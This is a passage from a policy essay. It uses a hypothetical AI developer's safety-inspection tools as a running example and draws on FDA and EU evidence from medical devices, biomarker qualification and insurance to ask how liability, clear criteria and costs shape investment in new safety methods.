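Liability has less effect on a developer that could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose Ashdown has assets of $1 billion, and its model has a one in 200 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but Ashdown can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $5 million. If the inspection tools halved the risk for a year at a cost of $10 million, they would prevent $25 million of expected damage but save Ashdown only $2.5 million, so it would not build them even if the law were perfectly clear.

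Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". One remedy is to require it to buy insurance. If an insurer covered the full damage and charged Ashdown the expected cost, the annual premium would be $50 million. Building the tools would cut the premium to $25 million, so Ashdown would gain $15 million after paying for them. Without a legal requirement, however, Ashdown would have little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay.

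*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines when insuring companies would reduce harm overall. Insurance can make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, so it improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect. An insurer can monitor its customers, charge careful ones less, make customers pay part of each claim, or refuse coverage. It can also fund safety research, as American car insurers did when they jointly supported an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

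Trout thinks the case for insurance is strongest for large accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because bystanders cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy a product they know is dangerous. Insurers also have room to improve safety in frontier AI because developers are racing for market share, some may be overconfident, and safety research has large upfront costs but can benefit competitors for free. An insurer that covered several developers could spread the research costs and share the results among them.

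Trout doesn't expect this to happen without government action. He recommends requiring insurance for catastrophic risks only, and encouraging a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders). He would also ban "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself. A captive would leave the risk with the company that was supposed to transfer it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he says it did not fund the research.

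His framework is qualitative, so it does not predict how much more developers would invest. It addresses new safety technology, but not how a developer would choose between a familiar method and an unfamiliar one. That choice depends on the insurer, because Ashdown gets the lower premium only if the insurer believes that the inspection tools halve the risk. If the insurer trusts only test scores, Ashdown faces the same uncertainty about acceptance as before, except that the insurer decides instead of the regulator.

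The insurer may still be a better judge than a regulator, because it loses money if it rewards useless evidence or ignores useful evidence. But it would have few past catastrophes to learn from. Trout also acknowledges that critics have found insurers charging too little to win customers, and encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by checking boxes or hiding information.

### More spending or better evidence

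The main reply to this position is that a duty can lead firms to produce more evidence but not better evidence. A firm facing a penalty will spend money on the cheapest way to reduce its chance of paying, which may be paperwork if officials cannot recognise good evidence.

Suppose the officials in the earlier example judge a safety file partly by how thorough it looks. Each dollar spent on consultants and documents improves their opinion of it by one unit, while a dollar spent on the inspection method improves it by only half a unit because the method is unfamiliar. With a standard deviation of 5 and a penalty of 20, the firm spends 14.8, all of it on documents. If the penalty doubles, it spends 17.6, again all on documents. Researchers studying safety budgets would count this increase as a success.

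The problem remains even if the familiar method is a real one. Inspection was worth 25 to Ashdown if accepted, and the test battery was worth a certain 18, so Ashdown needed a better than 72% chance of acceptance to prefer inspection. If a new law made approval twice as valuable, the methods would be worth 50 and 36. Ashdown would be more willing to invest in one of them, but the threshold for preferring inspection would still be 72%, so higher stakes can increase total investment without changing which method Ashdown chooses.

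Liability for actual harm is different, because a method that works can reduce a developer's expected damages even if no official accepts it. Suppose inspection would reduce Ashdown's expected damages by 5.5 more than the battery would, regardless of the regulator's decision. Inspection with a 50% chance of acceptance would then be worth 12.5 + 5.5 = 18, the same as the battery, and any larger reduction would make inspection the better choice.

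This works best under strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, so a court has no standard of care to interpret. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if a court finds it was careless, so it must guess whether the court will regard inspection as reasonable care. It may again prefer the method everyone else uses. Even strict liability does little to influence a developer that could not pay, or one that expects any disaster to happen long after its current managers have left.

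Clear criteria would not necessarily prevent paperwork either, since a firm can complete a detailed checklist as mechanically as it can assemble a vague safety case. It matters more whether regulators give credit to the evidence that reveals danger. A regulator could improve its judgement by comparing each developer's safety evidence with later incidents, then giving less credit to methods that had missed them. Developers would not need to know the passing score in advance, but they would have to believe that the regulator would make this comparison and act on it.

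## Medical devices: clearer criteria or lower costs?

Most of the arguments so far rest on models and on invented figures like Ashdown's. Medical devices provide evidence from real companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published detailed criteria for some kinds of device but not for others, and has moved some kinds to an easier route to market. Researchers have studied what happened after each of these changes.

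### Three classes of device

The FDA has regulated devices since 1976 and sorts them by risk. The maker of a Class I product, such as a tongue depressor, generally only has to register its factory. The maker of a Class II product usually has to show, through the 510(k) process, that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A Class III product, such as a pacemaker, generally needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that it is safe and effective. Devices unlike anything on the market start in Class III, although since 1997 their makers have been able to petition for a lower class.

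These routes differ greatly in cost. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, which spent an average of $24 million on FDA requirements for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

Class III also leaves more doubt about what officials want. A drug company normally runs three phases of randomised trials. As Stern explains, a device maker may use controlled trials, partially controlled trials or studies with no matched control group, as long as experts can "fairly and responsibly" conclude that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The rule covers both pacemakers and breast implants, so it is hard to make it more specific. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular believed it was close to approval for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts. The FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which took three more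 years and cost $30 million.

### The pioneer's delay

Stern studied the effects of this doubt by measuring how long the FDA took to approve devices. The data cover 847 high-risk devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA groups devices into narrow categories called product codes, and Stern compared the first applicant in each code with the first company to apply after the FDA approved that applicant's device.

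The pioneer spent 34% longer in review, or 7.2 months. This estimate accounts for the year, the medical specialty, the company and its past approvals, and whether the device qualified for faster review. The second, third and fourth applicants in a code faced no clear delay. Among 693 drugs, by contrast, each later place in the order of entry added about 2% to the approval time. A later version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), gives the same estimate of the delay for devices.

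A 7.2-month delay costs fairly little by itself. Stern puts the cost at a little over 7% of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market, counting what the company could have earned by investing its money elsewhere. Another rough estimate of the loss is about 8% of the device's lifetime revenue. Ashdown's inspection method needed a 40% chance of acceptance to be worth building. Raising its cost by 7% or cutting its value by 8% would increase this to about 43%, which would matter only if the method was barely worth building.

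However, Stern's data may miss larger losses because they don't cover requests for more evidence or abandoned projects. The FDA formally rejects almost none of the devices that complete the approval process. A company is probably in greater danger of being asked for more evidence, as Acorn was, or of running out of money and giving up before then.

### New technology or unclear requirements

Pioneers may wait longer simply because officials need time to understand a new technology. Stern tested this explanation on devices that were first in their product code but used technology the FDA already knew.

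Implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, are one example. The FDA approved the first in the 1980s. From 1997 it gave some later models new product codes because their design had changed, for instance from one electrode in the heart to two. Officials understood defibrillators well by then, so if unfamiliar technology caused the delay, the first device in each new code should have passed review quickly.

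Stern sorted heart devices into eight families, including defibrillators, pacemakers and replacement valves. The first device in a new code took 5.3 to 7.2 months longer than later ones, after controlling for whether it was the first in its family. Being first in the family had no detectable effect of its own. Stern concludes that the delay came mainly from uncertainty about the content and format of the application, such as which tests to include and how officials should judge the results.

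The comparison cannot rule out a large effect of new technology, because at most eight devices were first in their family, one for each family. Stern's main estimate is that being first shortened the review by 1.1 months, with a standard error of 5.6 months, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 12 months shorter to 10 months longer. A new product code also reflects a change in design, so devices with new codes were not entirely familiar.

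### Faster approvals after guidance

If unclear requirements slow approval, publishing clear ones should speed it up. Between 2008 and 2010 the FDA issued four guidance documents that explained how it would evaluate nine types of heart device. They covered heart valves, two groups of stents (small tubes that hold an artery open), and catheters that destroy tissue causing irregular heartbeats. Average approval times fell in all four groups.

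| Device | Months to approval before guidance | Months after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| Intravascular stents | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 |
| Ablation catheters | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Approvals might have become faster over time anyway, so Stern matched each device with two similar heart devices whose types never received guidance. Guidance shortened approval times by an estimated 6.1 months, or about 40%.

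This is the most direct evidence that clear criteria help, but manufacturers submitted only 15 of the 64 devices after the FDA had published guidance. The FDA also tended to publish guidance once it understood a technology. It had received applications for five drug-eluting stents, and approved four, before it published guidance on them. That experience could have both sped up later reviews and enabled officials to write the guidance. Stern matched devices partly on their order of entry and on past approval times for their type, but this may not capture how much officials had learned.

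The timing of the data may also make approvals after guidance look faster than they were. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 because more recent years would include only the fastest approvals, with slower applications still under review. The guidance came after 2007, so the data on its effects could have the same bias. Matching on the year of submission should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

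Even if guidance caused the whole improvement, it came too late to help the pioneers. A company deciding whether to go first would still face the old uncertainty and would know that its rivals might later get a clearer and faster process. Such guidance could therefore encourage free riding. Stern recommends publishing guidance earlier and encouraging companies to help the FDA develop evaluation standards before they apply.

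The FDA planned to issue up to 29 device guidance documents in 2025 but had issued only 15 by October, according to FDA Law Blog's *Where Have All the Good Guidance Gone?* (2025), and it planned no more than 21 for 2026. Some of its guidance covers products that have been on the market for decades. For example, an FDA list includes performance criteria for dental implants, published in October 2024. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the average 510(k) review took about a week longer in the first half of 2026, at roughly 156 days, but such a small change could have many causes.

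### Who goes first

Stern's closest evidence on whether companies invest less concerns which companies become pioneers, since approval times do not measure investment. Stern classified a company as financially constrained if it was privately held, had annual revenue of no more than $500 million and did not belong to a larger company. In heart devices, constrained firms made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on how Stern treated firms that larger companies later bought.

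The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is small. Under one of the three definitions the difference could easily be due to chance, and under the other two the evidence is only moderately strong. The difference also does not show that unclear criteria were the reason, because a small company may be unable to afford a $75 million process even if it knows exactly what the FDA requires.

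### When the FDA lowers a device's class

Rogers has better data on investment, including patents, applications to the FDA and the number of companies entering each market. The study examines what happened after the FDA moved established device types to a lower class. Soft contact lenses, for example, went from Class III to Class II, and ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I.

The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares changes in two groups. Suppose that patents for a reclassified device rise from 8 a year to 22, while patents for a similar device that kept its class rise from 8 to 10. The estimated effect of reclassification is the extra 12 patents a year, or 150% of the original level. This estimate is reasonable only if patents in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Rogers found no sign that the groups had been diverging over the previous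 decade, and obtained broadly similar results with three different comparison groups.

Rogers also left out changes that manufacturers had requested, because companies might ask for a lower class when they already have new products in development. Patents did jump in the year the FDA announced those changes. The remaining changes were hard to predict, and the one for contact lenses took almost a decade.

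| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Patents and new devices submitted rose by 140–315% | Patents rose by 62%, but not significantly against the closest comparison group |
| New companies | Up 600%, measured by submissions | Up 72%, measured by patents |
| Safety | No clear change in serious incidents, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations fell by 61–71% |
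| Patents that mention safety | No reliable change | The chance of at least one in a given year roughly doubled |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |

The first column is based on only 12 types of device, and the 600% rise in new companies started from an average of one per type every ten years. But the increase in patents was large. The new patents also received two to three times as many citations from other patents as earlier ones did, and their estimated market value doubled.

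The fall in hospitalisations could reflect changes in how often people used the devices or reported problems with them. Rogers found a similar fall in serious incidents per procedure for the 15 deregulated types where this could be calculated. Having more patents also raises the chance that at least one mentions safety. However, if patents rise by 62% and each is as likely as before to mention safety, that chance can rise by no more than 62%, so the extra patents alone would not explain a doubling.

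### Cost, clarity or liability

Moving a device to Class II cuts the average cost of dealing with the FDA from $75 million to $24 million. It also makes the FDA's decision easier to predict, because the company usually has to show that its device resembles one already on sale instead of persuading officials that its new trials are adequate. Either change could explain why companies develop more devices.

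Suppose a company has to pay the whole cost before it learns the FDA's decision. The table compares its expected profit, in millions of dollars, in two cases. In the first, the company knows the decision in advance because the criteria are clear. In the second, the cost is lower but the decision remains uncertain.

| Value if approved | Chance of approval | Cost of 75, answer unknown | Cost of 75, answer known in advance | Cost of 24, answer unknown |
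|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | −15 | 15 | 36 |
| 60 | 60% | −39 | 0 | 12 |
| 100 | 20% | −55 | 5 | −4 |

Either change makes the first device worth pursuing. If companies developed more devices like it after a reclassification, we could not tell which change was responsible. Clear criteria don't make the second device worth pursuing, because even certain approval would be worth less than the process costs. Lower costs don't make the third worth pursuing, but clear criteria do, because they let the company invest only when it knows that the FDA will approve the device.

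Rogers attributes the rise in innovation to lower costs and shorter delays, and some of the results support this. Submissions jumped immediately after devices moved to Class II, while patents rose gradually. This suggests that some companies already had finished products, perhaps on sale in Europe, that they had not considered worth taking through the Class III process. Patents also rose most among the smallest firms, as one would expect if a lack of money had held them back.

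Another result is consistent with clearer criteria having had an effect. Submissions rose by about 850% among the companies with the least experience of FDA reviews but by only about 50% among those with the most. Experienced companies may be better at coping with delays, or they may already know what officials want. In these data, a company's experience was unrelated to its size, so the difference is not simply between large and small firms. Rogers counts the need for regulatory know-how as part of the cost of regulation, which is reasonable for that study but means it cannot separate the effect of clearer criteria from that of lower costs.

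Liability is unlikely to explain the extra innovation after devices moved to Class II, because their makers kept much of their legal protection. In the period Rogers studied, a company sued by an injured patient could often defend itself by showing that it had met the requirements of Class II or III, but makers of Class I devices had no such defence. Moving a device from Class II to Class I therefore saved its maker money but exposed it to more lawsuits.

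This could explain why safety improved when the FDA required less. Large firms, which had more to lose in court, increased their safety-related patents the most and had larger falls in serious incidents. Small firms could escape large claims through bankruptcy, and did so more often after deregulation. In 2015 the FDA deregulated a group of devices whose makers had no such legal defence to lose, and safety did not detectably improve. If lower costs or more competition had caused the earlier improvement, safety should have improved again.

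This is good evidence that liability can matter more than clear criteria, at least for familiar products. Rogers finds that safety results were better for older types of device. He estimates that moving a device to Class II stops making it less safe once its type has been in use for about 30 years. For a move to Class I, the figure is about 63 years. For younger types, whose faults companies and officials are still discovering, review before sale may prevent harm that lawsuits would only punish afterwards. Rogers also suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance.

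However, patents that mention safety usually describe safer products rather than better ways to show that a product is safe. A company facing lawsuits might redesign its ventilator tubing without improving its testing methods. The study therefore provides strong evidence on investment in products but little on investment in assurance methods.

### What demanding tests are worth

More patents and products do not necessarily leave patients better off. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared the markets for heart stents in the United States and Europe from 2004 to 2013. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. In Europe, private certifiers known as notified bodies checked that a stent was safe and performed as intended, for which smaller, cheaper trials were usually enough.

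| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Stents with a published trial before sale | 86% | 20% |
| Typical number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Typical total length of those trials | 28 months | 19 months |

European doctors had more stents to choose from, and they got the ones that eventually reached America an average of ten months before American doctors did. But they knew less about the stents they were using. Grennan and Town studied European hospitals' use of stents that were still in American trials. Use of these stents increased and became steadier over time. Neither happened with stents that were not in American trials, which suggests that doctors learned from the trials and valued the results. Doctors appeared to learn almost nothing from ordinary use, since nobody systematically linked each stent to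 the patient's outcome.

Grennan and Town then built a model to find the best trial length, balancing better information against higher costs and later access. In the model, Europe would have done best to require 16 or 17 more months of trials, which would have increased the benefit to consumers by about 5% to 7%. The FDA's requirements were close to the best level. Europe was also benefiting from American trials without paying for them, and allowing for this cut the gain from stricter European rules by more than half.

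Tougher rules would have reduced the number of new products. With just three more months of trials, 78 new stents would have reached the market over ten years if no company had dropped out, but only 46 if companies had dropped out whenever the trials would have cost more than they expected to earn. Patients would still have gained, because the stents kept off the market tended to be the worse ones. An increase in new products like the one Rogers found therefore does not by itself show that patients benefit.

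If better methods had made each month of trials provide five times as much information, the best extra requirement would have fallen to between 10 and 12 months, and the gain to consumers would have risen to about 14% or 15%. A rule that fixed the length of trials would waste part of this gain by making companies continue after they had learned enough. If the rule instead specified how precise the evidence must be, companies would have a reason to develop better methods, because they could then finish sooner.

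However, companies would not capture all of the benefit. Grennan and Town find that longer trials often cost manufacturers more than they gain from them, so manufacturers may not run enough trials unless a regulator requires it. More learning after approval could reduce the need for such a requirement. If doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, the best policy would require no additional trials before sale.

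These estimates are for one type of device, and Grennan and Town warn against applying them to others. If the quality of new stents had been half as uncertain, longer trials would have brought little benefit. The model also takes the supply of new designs as given. If stricter rules discourage companies from starting research, the model overstates their value.

### Europe's stricter device rules

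The European Union has since become much more demanding. It adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017, partly in response to scandals such as the one over faulty PIP breast implants. Svempe (2024) notes in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* that companies used to prefer Europe. In a 2010 survey, 75% of them rated their experience with European regulation as excellent or very good, compared with 16% for the FDA. They also found the European process more predictable.

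That advantage has largely gone. An industry survey cited by Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026) in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* found that certification took an average of 19 to 22 months. A separate survey of manufacturers found that they increasingly sought their first approval and launch outside the EU. That finding concerns where companies introduce products and does not show that they develop fewer.

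Complaints about the new rules focus more on higher costs than on missing guidance. Svempe reviewed the research on obstacles under the rules and linked 18 sources to increased expenses, 13 to a shortage of notified bodies and 8 to missing guidance. The obstacle researchers discussed most is not necessarily the largest, but in another survey 70% of respondents named cost as their greatest challenge.

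Better guidance would not help with some requirements, which are already clear but almost impossible to meet. A manufacturer can sometimes avoid running its own trial by showing that its product is equivalent to an existing one. For a Class III device, this requires a contract that gives the manufacturer continuing access to the other product's full technical documentation, and a competitor is unlikely to sign one. Software makers may also have to compare their algorithms with ones that their rivals keep secret.

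Much of the delay also has little to do with acceptance criteria. Large companies seeking approval of a device's technical documentation typically waited about six months for the review to begin and another four between a positive recommendation and the certificate. The review itself took almost 14 months. More reviewers and faster paperwork could shorten the process without changing the evidence that companies must provide.

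Azamatov and colleagues also describe a 2026 economic model of how European rules affect device development. In the model, giving Class III devices three more years of patent protection would increase development effort aimed at Europe by about 13% if companies could sell only there, and total effort by 5.6% if they could sell in both Europe and the United States. The extra years would make approval more valuable but no easier to predict. Both increases are simulated, and nobody has checked them against actual research spending.

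New European limits on certification times, which apply from 25 February 2027, may provide a better test. Notified bodies will have 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the company's quality system, 90 days to assess technical documents and 20 days to issue a decision and certificate. The four limits add up to less than nine months, although notified bodies can pause the clock a limited number of times. The limits don't change what evidence companies must provide, so a rise in European launches would suggest that slow and unpredictable reviews had been deterring companies.

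From January 2028, notified bodies must also publish their median times and costs, so researchers will no longer have to rely on what manufacturers report. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader reform that would simplify other procedures and create priority reviews for breakthrough devices. If it passes soon, researchers will again have to separate the effects of several changes made at about the same time.

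## Drugs: what happens when methods can be accepted in advance

The FDA was judging products in the device studies, but for drugs it also judges methods. A developer can ask the FDA to qualify a way of measuring how a drug affects patients. Once the method is qualified, any company may rely on it in its own applications. This is the closest parallel to a regulator that accepts Ashdown's inspection method before anyone submits a model. If doubt about acceptance were the main obstacle to new methods, companies should be keen to use such a programme, but few have completed it.

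### Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints

A biomarker is a measurable sign of a process in the body, such as a disease or a response to treatment. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* gives as examples chloride in sweat, used to confirm cystic fibrosis, and a blood protein used to track prostate tumours. Drug companies use biomarkers to choose patients and doses and to detect side effects early.

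Some biomarkers can also serve as surrogate endpoints, which stand in for the outcome that patients care about. A company testing a drug to prevent strokes can measure blood pressure instead of waiting years for strokes to happen. But a surrogate can mislead if patients with a better reading live longer only because their disease was milder to begin with. A drug that improves the reading may then do nothing for them. According to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), the FDA therefore wants data from several randomised trials to qualify a surrogate, showing that when a treatment changes the surrogate, it also changes the outcome.

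A surrogate that works for one disease can fail for another. The time until a tumour grows predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA withdrew its approval of the drug bevacizumab for breast cancer after further trials found no effect on survival. The FDA therefore qualifies a biomarker only for a stated context of use.

### Shorter trials and cancer research

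A good surrogate is worth a lot of money because it shortens trials. Companies usually patent a drug before testing it in people, so each extra year of trials leaves one year less to sell it without competition. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, examined whether this discourages companies from developing drugs that take a long time to test.

The study grouped cancer patients by type of cancer and how far it had spread, and counted the clinical trials for each group. Trials that have to wait for deaths take longer when patients survive longer, so the study used five-year survival rates as a stand-in for trial length. Groups that survived longer attracted less research. Those patients might need new drugs less, so the study also compared private research with public research, which depends less on patents. Private research favoured patients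 with short survival times more strongly than public research did.

The FDA relied on short-term surrogates in 92% of approvals for blood cancers and 53% for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment, according to the Institute for Progress's summary of the study. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. If that effect compounds, a surrogate that saved three years would raise investment by 23% to 86%.

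Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, such as how easily doctors can take repeated samples, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap. The estimate also concerns time saved. An accepted surrogate makes approval both faster and more predictable, and the study cannot isolate the value of predictability, a problem that also arose with reclassified devices. The extra money also went into drugs, and someone still had to pay for the research that made the surrogates acceptable.

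### Three stages and their targets

The FDA set up its Biomarker Qualification Program in 2007 to encourage that research. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave the programme its current three stages, and guidance in 2020 added target times for each review. Friends of Cancer Research's *The Biomarker Qualification Program* compares these targets with actual review times.

| Stage | What the developer submits | Target for review | Median review |
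|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | A proposed biomarker and its context of use | 3 months | 6 months |
| Qualification plan | A plan for studying and validating the biomarker | 6 months | 14 months |
| Full qualification package | The complete evidence | 10 months | No project had finished this stage under the 2016 process by July 2025 |

The targets do not bind the FDA, and publishing them did not speed up the first stage, the review of a letter of intent. That review took a median of 13.4 months for projects accepted after the 2020 guidance.

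Developers take even longer than the FDA. They took a median of 31 months to prepare a qualification plan, and 47 months when the plan was for a surrogate endpoint. A project that took the median time at each step would need 51 months to get its plan accepted, including the 31 months of preparation. If the FDA had met both of its targets, the total would still have been 40 months.

Some of that preparation may be slow because developers do not know what to prepare. Michael Montalto, a former chief scientific officer of PathAI, said the company's project had suffered from long gaps between stages and from "not really understanding what the agency would accept for validation". This is one person's account, but it describes uncertainty about what will be accepted, within a programme meant to remove that uncertainty.

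### Eleven biomarkers in almost two decades

*Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) counts every project in the FDA's database. By 1 July 2025 the programme had accepted 61 projects and qualified eight biomarkers. Half of the accepted projects had not moved beyond the letter of intent, and only five concerned surrogate endpoints. All eight qualified biomarkers were reviewed before the 2016 reform introduced the three-stage process, which had yet to qualify any.

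The FDA then qualified three more in November and December 2025, its first since 2018. One was PathAI's software for assessing liver biopsies, which had taken more than five years. Another was bone density, as a surrogate endpoint in trials of osteoporosis drugs. The project behind it, SABRE, began in 2013.

Bone density should have been an easy case because doctors had measured it for decades, and so many trials had recorded it that SABRE could use existing data. A new biomarker lacks that evidence, and the Institute for Progress suggests that qualifying one as a surrogate could take several decades. The Institute is extrapolating from a single project, but a new biomarker would plausibly take longer than bone density did.

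The late burst has not continued so far. By 1 January 2026, 11 biomarkers had qualified and another 63 projects were in development, only ten of which had an accepted qualification plan (FDA, 2026). *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Singh Deo, 2026) reports that the total was still 11 at the end of July. ISTAND, a sister programme for unusual methods, had 27 projects in development at that point and had not qualified anything since it opened in November 2020.

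These totals don't show how many biomarkers deserved to qualify. Some of the stalled projects may rest on weak science, and qualifying those biomarkers would mislead every company that relied on them. But a programme that was mainly filtering out bad biomarkers would presumably reject them. Developers or the FDA had formally ended only four of the 61 accepted projects, and most of the rest were waiting.

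### Why companies stay away

Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) draws on a working group that included staff from drug companies such as Amgen, Genentech and AstraZeneca. These companies would benefit from easier qualification, so their complaints warrant some caution, but they know why they avoid the programme.

One part of the FDA qualifies biomarkers, but separate review divisions, each responsible for certain diseases, judge applications for new drugs. Companies are therefore unsure whether a division will rely on a qualified biomarker or ask them to justify it again, especially if their use is near the limits of what it was qualified for. Extending the qualification to cover other uses can mean repeating much of the process.

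A related programme gives some support to this worry. The FDA also qualifies clinical outcome assessments, such as questionnaires that measure how patients feel or function, but companies rarely use the qualified ones as the main measure in the trials that support approval. Companies may distrust the qualification, or the assessments may not suit their drugs.

The FDA has also been slow to explain what evidence it wants. Its earlier guidance described the procedure but stated that it did "not address the evidentiary standards", BioPharm International reported. *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification* (Lavezzari and Womack, 2015), an industry survey, identified agreement on those standards as a key factor in getting biomarkers qualified. In February 2026 the FDA tried to help by revising its outline of what a letter of intent should contain and updating the process for requesting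 early meetings, according to Pharma Now.

Even perfectly clear criteria would not stop free riding, because the programme is designed to let other companies use a biomarker that one developer paid to qualify. In 2016, Janet Woodcock, then a senior FDA official, said of biomarkers that "there's really no one in charge of developing them".

An example with invented figures shows how doubt and free riding combine. Suppose a biomarker saves a company $20 million on each drug it tests. Convincing the FDA to accept it for one drug costs $10 million, while qualifying it for everyone costs $30 million.

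If ten companies have one suitable drug each and all take the single-drug route, each gains $10 million and together they gain $100 million. Qualification would raise the total to $170 million, but the company that paid for it would lose $10 million while the other nine gained $20 million each. No single company would pay for qualification unless it had more than three suitable drugs.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a review division ignores the qualification and asks for the $10 million of evidence anyway. This adds an expected $5 million to the cost of each drug, so a company now needs more than six suitable drugs before it will pay for qualification. The doubt also weakens the case for sharing the cost. If all ten companies split the bill, each would gain $17 million if qualification were reliable, but only $12 million with this doubt. Each can get $10 million alone, and the extra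 $2 million is hardly worth the trouble of organising ten competitors.

In this example, making qualification reliable helps a good deal but does not persuade a company with one drug to invest, whereas sharing the cost does. The FDA acknowledges on its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Programs* page that a single organisation often lacks the resources to produce a qualified tool, and it encourages partnerships between companies and nonprofits. The nonprofit Critical Path Institute helped to qualify a set of kidney-safety biomarkers in 2018.

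The FDA's qualification programme is also short of money. Drug companies' fees fund the review of their products but not the programme, so its projects compete for staff with fee-funded work that has deadlines. A proposal in the talks over the next fee agreement could bring the programme more resources, according to Pink Sheet, a trade publication. The current agreement runs until September 2027.

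In May 2026 the FDA also announced a biomarker "incubator", in which its own staff will gather data from many sources. The first project is on kidney damage caused by drugs. AgencyIQ notes that the FDA may use the incubator for biomarkers that nobody has proposed for qualification. If it works, the FDA will be doing some of the research that no company wants to pay for.

### Acceptance one drug at a time

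Companies still develop biomarkers despite the programme's poor record. More than 90% of the biomarkers used in clinical development need no approval, according to Ann Mongan, a research director at Bristol Myers Squibb, quoted in *The slow march of clinical biomarkers to become surrogate endpoints* (Fattorini, 2026). Companies use these biomarkers to learn how their drugs are working, which is useful whether or not the FDA accepts them.

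When a company needs the FDA to accept a biomarker, it can present the evidence as part of a single drug's application. This is often faster because the work follows the drug's timetable, and it also lets the company keep its data private. But acceptance normally covers only that drug, so the next company may have to start again. If the first drug fails, what the FDA learned about the biomarker may never become public.

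A biomarker can also gain acceptance gradually, as evidence from many companies accumulates. In multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, researchers wanted to use the absence of detectable cancer cells as an early sign that a treatment works. An FDA advisory committee voted 12 to 0 in favour of this use. Mongan thought a unanimous vote might mean the regulator had waited too long, since nobody had any objections left by then.

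The FDA accepts new methods that have not been qualified in advance, and companies pay for them. But getting a method accepted for a single drug does not produce evidence that others can reuse. Judging only by the 11 qualified biomarkers would greatly overstate the extent to which uncertain acceptance has deterred investment.

The single-drug route is also uncertain, however. In February 2026 the FDA declined to approve Regenxbio's gene therapy for a rare inherited disease, partly because it objected to the surrogate endpoint. Fattorini links doubts about the FDA's view of biomarkers to repeated changes among its senior officials, including Vinay Prasad, who has criticised the use of biomarkers in faster approvals. Mongan was less worried and expected the science to prevail whoever was in charge.

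Companies tend to see such decisions as inconsistent. *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a set of preliminary proposals from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (July 2026), reports regulators' response that two decisions may differ because the diseases, drugs or evidence differ. Both sides could be right, but outsiders cannot easily check because the FDA publishes little of its reasoning. The proposals include more public case studies, which would show companies why one surrogate succeeded and another failed.

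The FDA has also begun to address the problem for particular groups of drugs, and in October 2026 it announced a new framework for reviewing treatments for rare diseases. An analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought the framework might leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

### Old methods face a lower bar

Case-by-case acceptance can also protect weak methods. The 2016 law made the FDA publish a list of surrogate endpoints it considers acceptable, and the list largely reflects past decisions. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, no published analysis had combined trials to check whether treatments that changed the surrogate also helped patients. Of the other 15, only three showed consistently strong links.

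A company choosing between an old surrogate and a better new one therefore has a reason to prefer the old one. The FDA may accept the old surrogate because it has done so before, while the new one needs evidence from several trials and perhaps a decade of work. Ashdown faced the same choice between its test battery and its inspection method.

Accepting new surrogates on weaker evidence would not necessarily help. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain. Several large trials of other treatments had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow patients' decline. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned in protest, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

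The FDA could remedy this by periodically reviewing its accepted surrogates and removing those that fail the test it sets for new ones. As with criteria that expire, the agency would have to honour its earlier decisions for trials already under way.

### Alternatives to animal tests

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it has to satisfy the FDA that the first doses are reasonably safe. Companies have traditionally relied on animal studies for this. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which became law in December 2022, removed the explicit reference to animal tests from the main provision on drug trials. It lists other methods companies may use, including cell tests, computer models and organ chips, which are small devices containing living human cells.

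This law made clear that the FDA may consider evidence from organ chips. But it did not ban animal tests or require the FDA to accept any particular substitute, so companies still have to guess how good their chip data must be.

In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for making animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, beginning with monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. Animals often respond to these drugs differently from people. The FDA also said that companies with strong evidence from other methods might receive a faster review, which gives them a reason to invest in those methods besides saving the cost of the animals.

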